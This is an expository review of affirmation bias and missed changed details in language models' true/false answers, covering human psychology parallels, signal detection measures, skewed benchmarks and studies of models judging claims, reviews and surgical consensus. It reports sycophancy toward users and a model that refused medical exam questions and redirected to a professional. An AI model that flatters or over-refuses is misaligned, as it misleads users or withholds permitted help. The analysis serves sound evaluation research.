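# Affirmation Bias and Missed Details in Language Models' Answers to True/False Questions

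## The two failures and their human counterparts

Language models can go wrong on true/false questions in two ways that are easy to confuse. The first, affirmation bias, is answering "true", "correct" or "yes" more often than the facts warrant. The second is missing a changed detail, which happens when someone alters a single fact in a statement or question (such as a name, number, date, relation or condition) and the model gives the same answer as before, even though the right answer has changed. People make both mistakes too, and psychologists had studied them for decades before chatbots existed.

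Take the statement "Sleeping Beauty slept for a hundred years after she pricked her finger", which is true of the fairy tale. Swap one name and you get "Snow White slept for a hundred years after she pricked her finger", which is false. Büttner (2002), in *Moses and the Ark*, a doctoral thesis on errors of this kind in people, used the pair as test material. Now suppose that a model calls both statements true. (This is an illustration, not a recorded result.)

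Two answers are not enough to distinguish between three possible explanations. The model may answer "true" to nearly everything, in which case it got Sleeping Beauty right by luck and would also accept "The Eiffel Tower stands in Berlin". Or it may reject the Berlin statement and accept Snow White only because she fits so well with fairy tales and long sleeps. Or a mild bias towards "true" and a weak response to the wrong name may together cause an error that neither would have caused alone.

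### How a model arrives at an answer word

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software then selects either the most probable token or a random one weighted by the probabilities. Someone studying a yes/no answer can skip the selection and read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Bhatt and Ivanova did this for 16 models in *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*. They pooled the variant tokens for each word and took the more probable word as the model's answer.

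Researchers usually work with the logarithms of these probabilities, called log-probabilities. A probability of 1 has a log-probability of 0, and the log-probability becomes more negative as the probability shrinks, to about −0.69 at 0.5 and about −2.30 at 0.1. If you subtract the log-probability of "false" from that of "true", the result is positive when "true" is more probable and negative when "false" is.

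Two causes can add up to produce one wrong answer. In a simplified example with invented numbers, a model starts with a score of +1.0, which makes "true" about 2.7 times as probable as "false". This starting score comes from the model's answer-word prior, the probability it gives to each answer word before the content of the question counts. The wrong name in the Snow White statement should lower the score a lot, but it lowers it by only 0.4, so the total is +0.6 and the model answers "true". The model would answer "false" if it had no starting lean, because the total would be −0.4, or if the wrong name lowered the score by 2.0, because the total would be −1.0. Real models don't keep the two parts in separate places.

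A bias toward affirming could enter at several points in a model's training. Pre-training, which comes first and uses most of the data, adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it gives more probability to the token that actually comes next in an enormous body of text. If affirmative answers are more common than negative ones in that text, the model may start out giving "yes" a higher probability. Instruction tuning continues the training on requests paired with good responses, so that the model answers a question instead of, for example, continuing it with more questions. Affirmative answers might be more common in those examples too. In preference training, people or other models compare alternative responses, and the training makes the preferred kind more likely. Raters who enjoy hearing that they are right could reward agreement.

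A model that says yes too often may favor the word "yes", have a truth bias, or agree with whatever the person asking seems to think. A truth bias is a tendency to judge statements true, and it shows up as much better accuracy on true statements than on false ones. These tendencies can lead to different answers to the question "Is it false that Snow White slept for a hundred years?" Favoring the word "yes" leads to "yes", which happens to be correct, while a truth bias leads to "no". Agreeing with the person could lead to either answer, depending on what the person has revealed about their own view.

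### Agreeing regardless of content

Survey researchers use the term acquiescence bias for respondents' tendency to endorse an assertion whatever its content. For example, people seeing the same weather can answer "Is the weather good?" differently from "Is the weather good or bad?" Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, cites an estimate by the survey methodologist Jon Krosnick that puts the effect at around 10%, and notes that survey design guides advise against yes/no and agree/disagree questions for this reason. Bhatt and Ivanova cite studies from 1999 to 2017 that found a similar yes-bias in children of various ages, cultures and languages, who said "yes" more often than the facts warranted.

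True/false tests in schools and universities are the closest human parallel to the tests researchers give models, because their statements also have known answers. *The Persistence of Erroneous Assent in True-False Tests* (Sweeney, 1942) reports that in 1934 Howard McClusky counted 1,796 errors on false statements and 1,174 on true ones in the final exams of four University of Michigan courses. The count alone proves little, since an exam with more false statements than true ones would produce the same gap. *Manipulating Response Set in the True-False Test* (Knight, 1972) reviews better evidence from the psychologist Lee Cronbach, who found in 1941 that students scored higher on true items than on false ones, and that the false items measured their knowledge more reliably and validly. That makes sense if students mark "true" when in doubt, since a "true" answer may then reflect either knowledge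 or uncertainty, while a "false" answer usually means the student had a reason.

Cronbach also worked out how such a habit affects scores. In a ten-item test with five true and five false statements, a student who knows nothing and marks five items "true" can score from 0 to 10. A second student who also knows nothing but marks seven items "true" can score only from 2 to 8, because at least two of the seven must be right and at least two must be wrong. If seven statements are true and three are false, the first student's range narrows to 2–8 and the second's moves up to 4–10. The second student then does better only because the habit matches the answer key. The same bias can distort models' test scores, and the usual precaution is a balanced set, in which "true" and "false" are correct equally often.

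By 1950 Cronbach had come to regard the lean toward "true" as a stable trait, something like a feature of personality. Knight suspected that the test itself was responsible, since true/false tests nearly always mention "true" first. She gave 315 psychology students one of five versions of a 74-item test. Four were true/false tests that varied the order of the options and how strongly the instructions stressed "true" or "false". The fifth turned each statement into a choice between two options. For example, "Role determinants of personality rest more on idiosyncratic experiences than on the socialization process" became a question about which of the two mattered more. The order of "true" and "false" had no significant effect, and heavy stress on "false" raised the number of "true" answers. But the lean fell to nearly zero in the two-option version, where students judged much the same facts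 but had no statement to affirm.

In a 1968 study that Knight also describes, the psychologist Miklich questioned whether students simply like to say "true". The test used nonsense items that nobody could answer from knowledge, half with wording typical of true test statements and half with wording typical of false ones. A general habit of agreeing should have led students to favour "true" on both halves. Instead, the more often a student marked "true" on one half, the less often that student did so on the other, which suggests that students were using the wording as a cue. Knight replied that the test was highly unrealistic, and that careful writing would remove such cues but probably leave some bias toward "true". This seems fair, but Miklich's result is still a warning that an excess of "true" answers can come from clever guessing as well as from a tendency to agree.

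The older explanation for people's tendency to say "yes" is social. Saying "yes" is polite, avoids confrontation, and defers to a questioner who presumably knows what they are talking about. A student may reason the same way about a teacher who wrote the test.

The other explanation, which goes back to the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, concerns how people process statements. Gilbert holds that people accept a statement in the act of understanding it, and that rejecting it is a separate, later step that takes effort. Steinberg calls this the "Spinozan" theory, after the philosopher Spinoza, and contrasts it with the "Cartesian" view that people first understand a claim and only then decide whether to believe it. Hildenbrand and Wiley (2025), in *Supporting comprehension*, use Gilbert's account to explain why students mark statements true more often than false. Knowles and Condon had already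 applied it to surveys, according to *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores*, proposing that respondents who lack the ability or motivation for the second step agree with everything, including pairs of statements that contradict each other.

Street and Richardson (2015), in *Descartes Versus Spinoza*, raise a serious objection to the evidence for Gilbert's view. The supporting experiments let people answer only "true" or "false". Someone who has understood a statement but not yet decided whether it is true has to pick one, and if they pick "true", the experiment records a belief they may not hold. The same objection applies to any test that forces a choice between two words.

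Knight's result doesn't decide between the social and processing explanations. Both predict that the lean should shrink when a question offers two options, because such a question contains no single assertion for the reader to accept automatically or to defer to as the teacher's.

### The Moses illusion

The human counterpart of a missed detail is an error called the Moses illusion. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, most people say "two", including people who know that it was Noah. The question has a false premise, meaning that it assumes something untrue instead of asking about it. Researchers have since written such questions for language models.

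Erickson and Mattson first demonstrated the Moses illusion in 1981. They warned participants that some questions might be faulty and asked four questions with a changed name or term. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) reports that people answered as if nothing were wrong 52.3% of the time, despite having the relevant knowledge. When Erickson and Mattson turned the questions into statements for a true/false judgment ("Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark"), the error rate fell to 26.5%. The new wording also moved the name to the front of the sentence, so the drop doesn't show that true/false judgments are safer. Emphasis alone makes a large difference. In a French study that Büttner lists, people missed the wrong name 9.2% of the time in sentences of the form "It was Moses who took two animals...", and 34.1% of the time when the emphasis fell on another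 part of the sentence.

In a further experiment, Erickson and Mattson varied the false name. Readers made the most errors when it was close in meaning to the right one, and "Nixon" fooled nobody. This suggests that readers pay at least some attention to the name.

*Partial matching in the Moses illusion* (Kamas, Reder and Ayers, 1996) reviews explanations that Reder and Kusbit had tested in earlier experiments. People don't seem to notice the error and politely ignore it. That would make errors easier to catch than to overlook, but participants told to answer the gist of a question were faster and more accurate than participants told to take it literally. Nor do people seem to skip over the wrong word, since they spent, if anything, longer reading it when they missed the error. Studying the facts beforehand made people faster and more knowledgeable but didn't help them catch more errors,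 which suggests that they don't miss errors because they fail to recall the right fact.

The remaining explanation is partial matching, in which a reader checks the terms of the question against memory and accepts them if they overlap enough. Readers often accept Moses in place of Noah because both are biblical figures, but they don't accept Nixon. This rule is usually sensible, since people rarely phrase a question exactly as the listener remembers the answer.

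Speckmann and Unkelbach tested the politeness explanation again with multiple-choice questions. The changed detail was in the question stem, the text before the answer options, and every question included "can't say" as an option. On average, the 98 students still gave the unsuspecting answer to 9.74 of 20 faulty questions and chose "can't say" for only 7.88. In this first experiment, the researchers always listed the options in the same order and didn't check whether the students knew the facts. The illusion persisted in three further experiments, which introduced shuffled options, a knowledge check and payment for correct answers. Payment reduced the illusion only slightly, so lack of effort can't be the main cause.

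The two failures interact even in people, which is the most useful result for the study of models. Kamas and colleagues had students read the relevant facts before the questions, with one word in capitals. Students who had read "NOAH took two animals" later fell for 24% of the faulty questions, against 33% for those who had read "Noah took TWO animals". They also said "can't say" slightly more often to questions with nothing wrong in them. Kamas and colleagues then measured the ability to tell faulty questions from sound ones separately from the general willingness to call a question faulty, and found no significant difference in ability. They concluded that the willingness had shifted, although that shift fell just short of statistical significance. In *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, Song and Schwarz found a similar trade-off. A hard-to-read font made people better at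 spotting the Moses error but worse at answering the correct version. Ability can change, though. Büttner summarises a later experiment by Kamas and colleagues in which a preliminary question that stressed how the two figures differ raised the detection rate to 59%, from 47% after an irrelevant one.

A model may make the same errors as people for different reasons. "Two" is a likely word after a question about animals and an ark, whoever the question names, which closely resembles partial matching. But the human evidence rests partly on reading times, which have no direct equivalent in a standard language model because it uses roughly the same amount of computation on every token. A model also has no teacher to please, although preference training might still make its answers agreeable.

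Bhatt and Ivanova used models to test a third explanation of the human yes-bias, that people say "yes" because they hear it more often. If that were right, models trained on human text should lean towards "yes" too. The 16 models showed no uniform lean, and Braun found that models often lean towards "no" in English. Bhatt and Ivanova infer that the bias in people is mainly social. This inference is suggestive at best, because half of their models were instruction-tuned and all of them learned from written text, where "yes" and "no" may be distributed quite differently than in the speech a child hears.

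## How a preference for one answer is told apart from knowledge

Suppose a researcher gives a model 100 true statements and 100 false ones. The model calls 90 of the true statements true, but also 60 of the false ones, so it gets 130 of 200 right, an accuracy of 65%. A second model with the opposite tendency calls only 40 of the true statements and 10 of the false ones true, and it also gets 130 right.

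Accuracy hides the difference because, on a balanced set, it depends only on the gap between two rates. Psychologists call the share of true statements that someone calls true the hit rate (H), and the share of false statements that they call true the false-alarm rate (F). Teaching notes from the University of Birmingham give the formula:

accuracy = 0.5 + (H − F) / 2

The gap is 0.3 for both models, since 0.9 − 0.6 and 0.4 − 0.1 come to the same thing.

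Real models show the same pattern. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, looked at a test of whether a model calls a software tool when it should and only then. Two small models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, scored 0.65 and 0.64 in balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on examples that need the tool and the accuracy on examples that don't. But gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool, even where it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have.

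### Measures of bias and of knowledge

The simplest measure of bias just counts answers. Bhatt and Ivanova used this one:

bias = (yes answers − no answers) / questions

The bias score runs from −1 for a model that always answers "false" to +1 for a model that always answers "true". The first model above answered "true" 150 times and "false" 50 times, so its bias is (150 − 50) / 200 = +0.5. A score of zero indicates no preference only when half the statements are true. If 80% of them were true, a perfect model would score +0.6.

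Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, avoid that problem by comparing two accuracies:

bias = accuracy where "yes" is right − accuracy where "no" is right

For the same model this is 0.9 − 0.4, again +0.5. The two formulas always agree on a balanced set if the model answers every question "yes" or "no". On a set that is 80% true, the first would rise to +0.68 while the second would stay at +0.5, so the second is safer when the set is uneven.

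Hasan and colleagues, who tested 29 models, also report the lower of those two accuracies, which they call the floor. Here it is 0.4. A model that always gives the same answer has a floor of 0, and a coin flip has a floor of 0.5. The floor helps identify models that favor one answer, but a low floor doesn't prove that a model knows nothing. The example model's floor is lower than a coin flip's, yet the model calls true statements true far more often than it calls false ones true, whereas a coin flip would call both true equally often.

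Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study people's judgments, separates the two things properly. It assumes that each statement produces some amount of evidence that it is true. For a language model, you can think of this as the log-probability of "true" minus that of "false". True statements usually produce more evidence than false ones, but the two groups overlap, and the respondent answers "true" whenever the evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in standard deviations. The criterion, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, then:

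d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations. It gives 0 for 0.5, about 0.25 for 0.6 and about 1.28 for 0.9. The example model has a d′ of about 1.03 and a c of about −0.77. A d′ of 0 would mean the model couldn't tell true statements from false ones at all. A negative c means the threshold is low, so the model answers "true" too readily.

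*Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the formulas and explains how to calculate them. Because z is infinite for rates of exactly 0 or 1, a common correction is to add 0.5 to each of the four counts (hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections).

The table also includes a model with the same 65% accuracy but no preference for either answer. The last column gives each model's accuracy on a set where 80% of the correct answers are "true".

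| Model | H | F | Accuracy | Bias | Floor | d′ | c | Accuracy, 80% true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leans to "true" | 0.90 | 0.60 | 65% | +0.5 | 0.40 | 1.03 | −0.77 | 80% |
| Leans to "false" | 0.40 | 0.10 | 65% | −0.5 | 0.40 | 1.03 | +0.77 | 50% |
| No lean | 0.65 | 0.35 | 65% | 0 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0 | 65% |

The two leaning models are equally good at telling true from false, and both are better at it than the model with no lean. If the model that leans toward "true" lost that lean with no change in d′, its accuracy would rise from 65% to about 70% on the balanced set but fall from 80% to about 70% on the set that is 80% true. An improvement can therefore look like a decline when the answer key is lopsided. The original 80% isn't much of an achievement, because a program that always prints "true" would get the same score on that set.

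Signal detection can't fully separate bias from knowledge, because c also depends on how hard the false statements are. Suppose the 100 false statements had been crude ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower stands in Berlin", and the model had called only 10 of them true. Then d′ would be 2.56 and c would be 0, so the same model would appear unbiased. This is a serious problem for studies of changed details, because a model that misses the detail produces false alarms, which look just like a lean toward "true". Dong and colleagues point out that a criterion from this kind of test depends on the benchmark's mix of examples, so researchers can't compare criteria across benchmarks. A test should at least include some crude false statements alongside the subtle ones.

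A model's d′ reflects only the knowledge that reaches its answers. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read from a model's internal activity whether a statement was true, using statements with and without negation. The probes were always or nearly always right in every model, but several base models (those with only pre-training) gave answers that didn't reflect this information. Further training corrected those answers. A low d′ can therefore mean that a model lacks the information, or that it has it but doesn't use it when answering. Laubrock's result is a good reason not to equate poor answers with ignorance, though it doesn't show that probes measure what a model "really" believes.

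### Benchmarks with too many "yes" answers

The distortion in the last column of the table has occurred in a real medical benchmark. PubMedQA contains questions taken from the titles of medical research articles, each answered "yes", "no" or "maybe". According to *PubMedQA* (2019), the right answer is "yes" for 55.2% of its 1,000 labelled questions, "no" for 33.8% and "maybe" for 11.0%, so a program that always printed "yes" would score 55.2%.

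Moëll, Farestam and Beskow (2025), in *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark*, translated these questions into Swedish and report scores for 16 models. If the translation kept the original labels, only Llama 3 70B (56.0%) and Llama 3.1 70B (56.8%) did better than the program that always prints "yes", and margins that small could easily be luck. Many models leaned toward "yes" or "maybe". Moëll and colleagues observe that the newer models tended to have a weaker yes-bias and therefore lower scores.

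This changed which model came first in the whole benchmark. OpenAI's o3 beat the older GPT-4 Turbo on each of the three other parts, and without the PubMedQA questions it would have led by about 93% to 89%. But o3 scored 40.6% on those questions, while GPT-4 Turbo scored 53.9%. The PubMedQA questions make up more than a third of the benchmark, so GPT-4 Turbo came first overall with 75.6%, against 73.6% for o3.

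The yes-bias probably isn't the whole explanation. Moëll and colleagues also blame translation errors, and age is an imperfect guide, since GPT-3.5 is older than GPT-4 Turbo and scored 27.4%. The Swedish questions average about eight words, which suggests that the models had to answer without the article abstract that comes with each original question. If so, they had little information, and a test like this mostly measures which answer a model gives when it doesn't know. "Maybe" would often have been a sensible reply, even though it was rarely the right one.

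BoolQ, a widely used set of yes/no questions, also has an uneven mix of answers. *BoolQ* (Clark, Lee and colleagues, 2019) pairs questions that people typed into Google with Wikipedia passages containing the answers. Always answering "yes" is right for 62.31% of the training questions, 62.17% of the development questions and 62.31% of the test questions. With that mix, the model in the table that leans to "true" would score about 71%, and the equally knowledgeable model that leans to "false" would score about 59%. A model that Clark and colleagues trained on the passages without the questions reached 66.74%. A BoolQ score in the sixties is therefore very weak evidence that a model can answer the questions.

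Other sets have an even larger share of "yes" answers. Clark and colleagues found that 80% of answers were "yes" both in QuAC, a set of conversational questions, and among the yes/no questions they extracted from MS MARCO, a larger question-answering set.

The BoolQ questions came from people who wanted to know the answer, so the surplus of "yes" seems to reflect what people ask. A lean toward one answer may not be an error. If 80% of the statements in a set are true, a doubtful one should usually be called true. A model with a d′ of 1.03 would get its best accuracy on such a set with a c of about −1.35, a much stronger lean than the example model has. Models may not adjust correctly to the mix, though. In a different task, Laubrock asked models to judge whether a person or an AI had written a text, and told them what share of texts to expect from each source. The base models adjusted their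 answers too little, and most of the models with further training adjusted them too much. A measured criterion therefore depends partly on the prompt, and a researcher who reports one should report the prompt as well.

### Getting a "yes" or "no" out of the model

All these measures start from a list of answers, and the way a researcher obtains the list can change the result.

One method, from Bhatt and Ivanova, compares the probabilities a model gives to "Yes" and "No". Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, did this for questions about whether a sentence was good English. For a grammatical sentence, they counted the answer as correct if "Yes" was more probable than "No". The method takes little compute and always produces an answer, but the model may have been about to write something else. If "Yes" has a probability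 of 2%, "No" has 1%, and the other 97% goes to the opening words of a refusal or an explanation, the researcher records a "yes" that users would rarely see.

The alternative to measuring first-token probabilities is to read the model's written reply. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that, on multiple-choice questions, first-token probabilities badly misrepresented what instruction-tuned models went on to write, especially on sensitive topics where refusals were likely. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that the written answers were more accurate and less biased toward particular options in all the models it covered. The gap was wider for models whose first token and written answer disagreed more often. Both results come from older models and questions with lettered options, so they don't show how large the problem is for yes/no questions today. But the two methods can give different estimates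 of the bias, so comparing a figure from one with a figure from the other would be unwise.

Researchers can also force the model to reply with one of two answers, which can make a reported bias disappear. An earlier study by Dentella and colleagues asked models whether 80 English sentences were grammatical and concluded that the models had a yes-bias. The models could reply however they liked, while the human participants had to press one of two keys. Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, gave four of the models the prompt that the people had seen, which asked for "C" if the sentence was correct and "N" if it wasn't. The yes-bias vanished in three of the four. Two of those three, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, also scored higher than the people on Dentella's answer key. The third, davinci3, stayed near chance, so a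 model can lose the bias without knowing which sentences are grammatical. It isn't clear which change to the prompt mattered, because the new one both restricted the reply and replaced "yes" and "no" with letters.

Forcing a model to choose between fixed answers is sometimes hard to avoid. Hasan and colleagues restricted one small model, Qwen3 4B, to "Yes" or "No" because up to 96% of its unrestricted replies were neither.

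When a model isn't forced to answer "true" or "false", the researcher has to decide how to count refusals. Suppose 30 of the example model's 50 "false" answers were actually replies like "I can't verify that". Counting them as "false" gives a bias of +0.5, as before. Counting them as neither answer but keeping them in the total gives (150 − 20) / 200 = +0.65. Dropping them gives 130 / 170, or about +0.76. Counting refusals as "false" therefore makes a yes-bias look smaller, and it can make an unbiased model appear to have a no-bias.

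Counting refusals as wrong answers causes a different distortion: it can make a strong bias look moderate. Hasan and colleagues count refusals this way and report a bias of +0.39 for DeepSeek-R1 7B. The model gave neither answer to 61.5% of the questions, and it almost never said "no" when "no" was right. Its bias would be close to +1 if they had counted only the questions it answered.

Two tests built on the same questions can score replies differently. *RAmBLA* (2024), which also uses PubMedQA, takes the first "yes" or "no" in the reply and records "null" if there is neither. This method can score answers that include extra words, but it would count "There is no doubt that the answer is yes" as a "no". Moëll and colleagues accept only the exact answer, on the grounds that a medical system should follow instructions. As a result, Llama 3.1 8B scored 6.36% on their doctors' exam, mostly because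 it refused to answer and told the user to see a medical professional, so the score barely reflects how much medicine the model knows.

### Asking the question in reverse

Answers alone don't show whether a yes-bias comes from a preference for the word "yes" or from a truth bias, a tendency to judge statements true. The usual test is to ask about each statement twice, once as "Is it true that...?" and once as "Is it false that...?", and see whether the model answers "yes" both times. This also balances the question set, since "yes" is the right answer to exactly one question in each pair. Contradictory answers don't prove a word preference, because the model may have misread the negative question.

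Dong and colleagues put numbers on this for decisions about tools. Their questions describe a situation, such as a very dry room, and ask whether using a certain tool there is a wise choice. A fixed rule scores each case from −3 to +3 according to how much the tool would help. The model's criterion is the score at which it would say "Yes" half the time, so a high criterion means that it is reluctant to recommend the tool. Dong and colleagues then reversed the question ("Is using the tool a mistake?"), so that "No" became the answer in favour of the tool. A preference for the word "No" makes a model look more reluctant in the first version and less reluctant in the second. If the true threshold is t and the word preference is b, then:

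criterion with the original question = t + b

criterion with the reversed question = t − b

The average of the two is t, and half the difference is b. Of the 16 models that Dong and colleagues tested this way, four had a b between +3 and +4 and a t close to zero, so their reluctance was almost entirely a preference for the word "No". The other twelve were still reluctant after correcting for that preference, and a single "no-bias" score would not have distinguished them from the first four.

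Researchers also need to control for the order in which a prompt lists the options. If the prompt always says "Answer true or false", a preference for "true" may be a preference for whichever option comes first, so the researcher has to run the question again with "false or true". Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, ran every choice between sentence A and sentence B in both orders and added up the log-probabilities, so that a constant preference for A or B cancelled out.

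Pasternak used similar arithmetic for yes/no questions. The test sentences came in pairs that differed only in emphasis. After "Who did Phil give a book to?", for example, "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is a good answer and "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is an odd one. Applied to a true statement and a false one, the rule counts the pair as correct if:

log P(yes | true) + log P(no | false) > log P(yes | false) + log P(no | true)

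Equivalently, "yes" must beat "no" by more for the true statement than for the false one. A preference for "yes" that adds the same amount to both margins does not affect the result. In the invented Snow White example, the false statement scored +0.6 in favour of "true". If the true statement about Sleeping Beauty scored +1.5, the model would call both statements true, but the pair would count as correct because 1.5 is more than 0.6.

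This is a good test of whether a wrong name affects the model at all, but it is very lenient. A difference of 0.01 would count as much as a difference of 5, and a user who asked about Snow White would still get the wrong answer.

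## Accepting false statements as true

Several research groups have found language models that label most false statements as true. The early results are the most extreme, but newer models show the same pattern, as do models that grade other models' work.

### Early cases

In *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) tested five models between February 2023 and January 2024. Each of seven short stories came with 20 statements to judge true or false. Ten were about facts in the story, and ten were about what the characters thought about each other's thoughts, which tests the ability psychologists call theory of mind. Half of each kind were true. LaMDA, a Google model with no instruction tuning, answered "true" to every statement and so scored 50%.

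LaMDA accepted false statements as true whether the question ended with "true or false?" or "false or true?". The order mattered more for some other models. PaLM, a larger Google model, answered "true" 73.2% of the time when "true" came first and 47.1% when "false" did. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the figures were 43.9% and 22.9%. GPT-4 answered "true" 47.5% of the time with either order.

Because the set was balanced, these totals are enough to work out how well each model did on true and false statements separately. If A is the overall accuracy and Y is the share of "true" answers, then:

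accuracy on true statements = A + Y − 0.5

accuracy on false statements = A − Y + 0.5

Across all conditions, PaLM got about 70% of the true statements right and 49% of the false ones. GPT-3.5 did better on false statements (74%) than on true ones (41%), as did GPT-4 (94% and 89%). Flan-PaLM, an instruction-tuned version of PaLM, gave nearly the same share of "true" answers in both orders but still did better on true statements (97%) than on false ones (81%). The majority answer of the people in the study was also right more often for true statements (99%) than for false ones (89%).

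*Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy* (Dentella, Günther and Leivada, 2023) found a yes-bias on questions about grammar. Half of the 80 test sentences broke a rule of English, for example by leaving out a verb deep inside a long sentence. Each model was asked "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" ten times per sentence. Two versions of GPT-3, davinci2 and davinci3, said "yes" 60.0% and 89.1% of the time, and ChatGPT said it 75% of the time. The models' overall accuracies were almost the same, between 55.6% and 59.0%. Combining these accuracies with the "yes" rates shows that davinci2 was right on 69% of the grammatical sentences and 49% of the ungrammatical ones, ChatGPT on 82% and 32%, and davinci3 on 95% and 17%.

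Counting every repeated answer understated the models' bias toward "yes". When Dentella and colleagues counted only each model's most frequent answer to each sentence, the share of "yes" rose from 74.7% to 85.0%.

Even so, davinci3's "yes" answers may not have reflected a tendency to treat the bad sentences as correct. Its yes-bias vanished when Hu, Mahowald and colleagues had it answer with "C" or "N" instead. Since "C" expresses the same verdict as "yes", a tendency to accept bad sentences should have persisted.

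Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024), in *Wisdom of the silicon crowd*, reported a similar tendency in forecasts. They asked 12 models for the probability of each of 31 events, using questions from a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. The average forecast was 57.35%, but only 14 of the events (45%) happened. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that this may be a machine equivalent of acquiescence bias. A preference for the word "yes" can't directly explain the high forecasts, since more than 99% of the replies were numbers.

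But 31 questions are too few to establish that there was a bias. If the models' forecasts had been perfectly calibrated, the expected number of events that happened would have been about 18, with roughly a one in ten chance of 14 or fewer.

### Research claims, hotel reviews and surgery

HealthDay (2026), a health news service, reported in March that ChatGPT had earned a "D" for judging whether more than 700 scientific claims were true. The article put ChatGPT's accuracy at 80%, or 60% after adjusting for guessing. It left out the study's most important figure: ChatGPT was right about only 16.4% of the false claims.

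In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) took 719 hypotheses from articles in marketing and management journals. They asked GPT-3.5 in 2024 and GPT-5 mini in 2025 whether each hypothesis was true, repeating the same prompt ten times. A hypothesis counted as true if the published research had supported it and false otherwise. Overall accuracy rose from 76.5% in 2024 to 80% in 2025, and accuracy on the false hypotheses rose from 13.6% to 16.4%.

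Cicek and colleagues don't say how many of the hypotheses were true. But a model that gets 16.4% of the false ones right can reach 80% overall only if at least 76% of all the hypotheses are true. A program that always answered "true" would therefore have scored at least 76%, and possibly more than ChatGPT did.

This also undermines the adjusted figure of 60%, which assumes that a guesser would be right half the time. Cohen's kappa, the statistic Cicek and colleagues name, is supposed to account for how common each answer is. It runs from 0 for agreement no better than chance to 1 for perfect agreement, and it can't be higher than about 0.23 with these accuracies.

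If 80% of the hypotheses had been true, GPT-5 mini's "true" answers would have been right about 82% of the time, so a manager would have learned almost nothing from them. Many of the errors were very consistent. GPT-5 mini gave the wrong answer all ten times for 13.9% of the hypotheses, although HealthDay stressed that ChatGPT often contradicted itself.

In *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025) gave eight models 100 truthful and 100 deceptive hotel reviews and asked whether each writer was being honest. The equal split makes their results easier to interpret. They used three prompts for every review, for a total of 4,800 judgments. The first prompt was neutral. In the second, they warned the models that the text might be deceptive, and in the third, they told them that exactly half of the texts were.

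The table covers the six models in the paper's main comparison, which pairs each reasoning model (one that works through intermediate steps before it answers) with another model from the same company. The two accuracy columns show averages over the three prompts, calculated from the reported totals where necessary.

| Model | Reasoning model | Accuracy, truthful reviews | Accuracy, deceptive reviews | "Truthful" answers, neutral prompt | "Truthful" answers, warning | "Truthful" answers, told half |
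|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | 98% | 16% | 94.5% | 93.0% | 85.0% |
| o3 | Yes | 74% | 65% | 57.5% | 49.5% | 56.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | No | 76% | 42% | 79.5% | 65.5% | 55.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 59% | 69% | 66.5% | 29.0% | 39.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | No | 58% | 47% | 60.0% | 53.5% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Yes | 85% | 28% | 92.5% | 69.0% | 74.5% |

Barkett and colleagues conclude that reasoning models have less truth bias, since they called 59.33% of the reviews truthful on average, compared with 71.00% for non-reasoning models. Two of the three pairs fit this conclusion, but DeepSeek's pair shows the opposite by a wide margin. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model outside the main comparison, caught only 7% of the deceptive reviews with the neutral prompt. Because the three pairs disagree, they are weak evidence that reasoning itself reduces truth bias.

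The prompt can even reverse which answer a model favors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet called 66.5% of the reviews truthful with the neutral prompt but only 29% after the warning, and its overall accuracy fell from 69.5% to 59.5%. Information about the proportion of deceptive reviews helped other models. For example, o4-mini identified 32% of the deceptive reviews once the prompt stated that half of the reviews were deceptive.

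Barkett and colleagues describe the pattern in GPT-4.1, R1 and o4-mini as sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user. This doesn't fit the experiment well, because the person asking never expresses a view about the review. If anything, the warning implies suspicion, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet moved furthest in that direction. Believing a stranger's review differs from agreeing with the user, even if the same training could encourage both.

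*Alignment Between Large Language Models and Consensus in Endoscopic Spinal Disc Surgery* (İyigün, Yurdakul and colleagues, 2026) reports the same tendency in more recent models. In January 2026, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated on a five-point scale how strongly they agreed that studies of a type of spinal surgery should always report each of 166 details, such as the speed settings of the devices. An international panel of surgeons had already voted on the same details and reached agreement on 98 of them, or 59%. The models chose one of the top two ratings far more often: 81.3% of the time for Claude, 87.3% for Gemini and 95.8% for GPT-5.2.

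All three models endorsed 31 items that fewer than half of the surgeons had supported, including the use of forceps and graspers (30% support). Of the items that at least 85% of the surgeons had supported, there was only one that any model failed to endorse. The thresholds aren't symmetrical, so the ratio of 31 to 1 probably exaggerates the imbalance, but the imbalance is still hard to explain without a strong lean toward agreement.

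The models did respond to the content, since their ratings put the items in roughly the same order as the surgeons did, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.71 (1 would mean the same order). In signal detection terms, they had some sensitivity but a very low threshold for agreeing.

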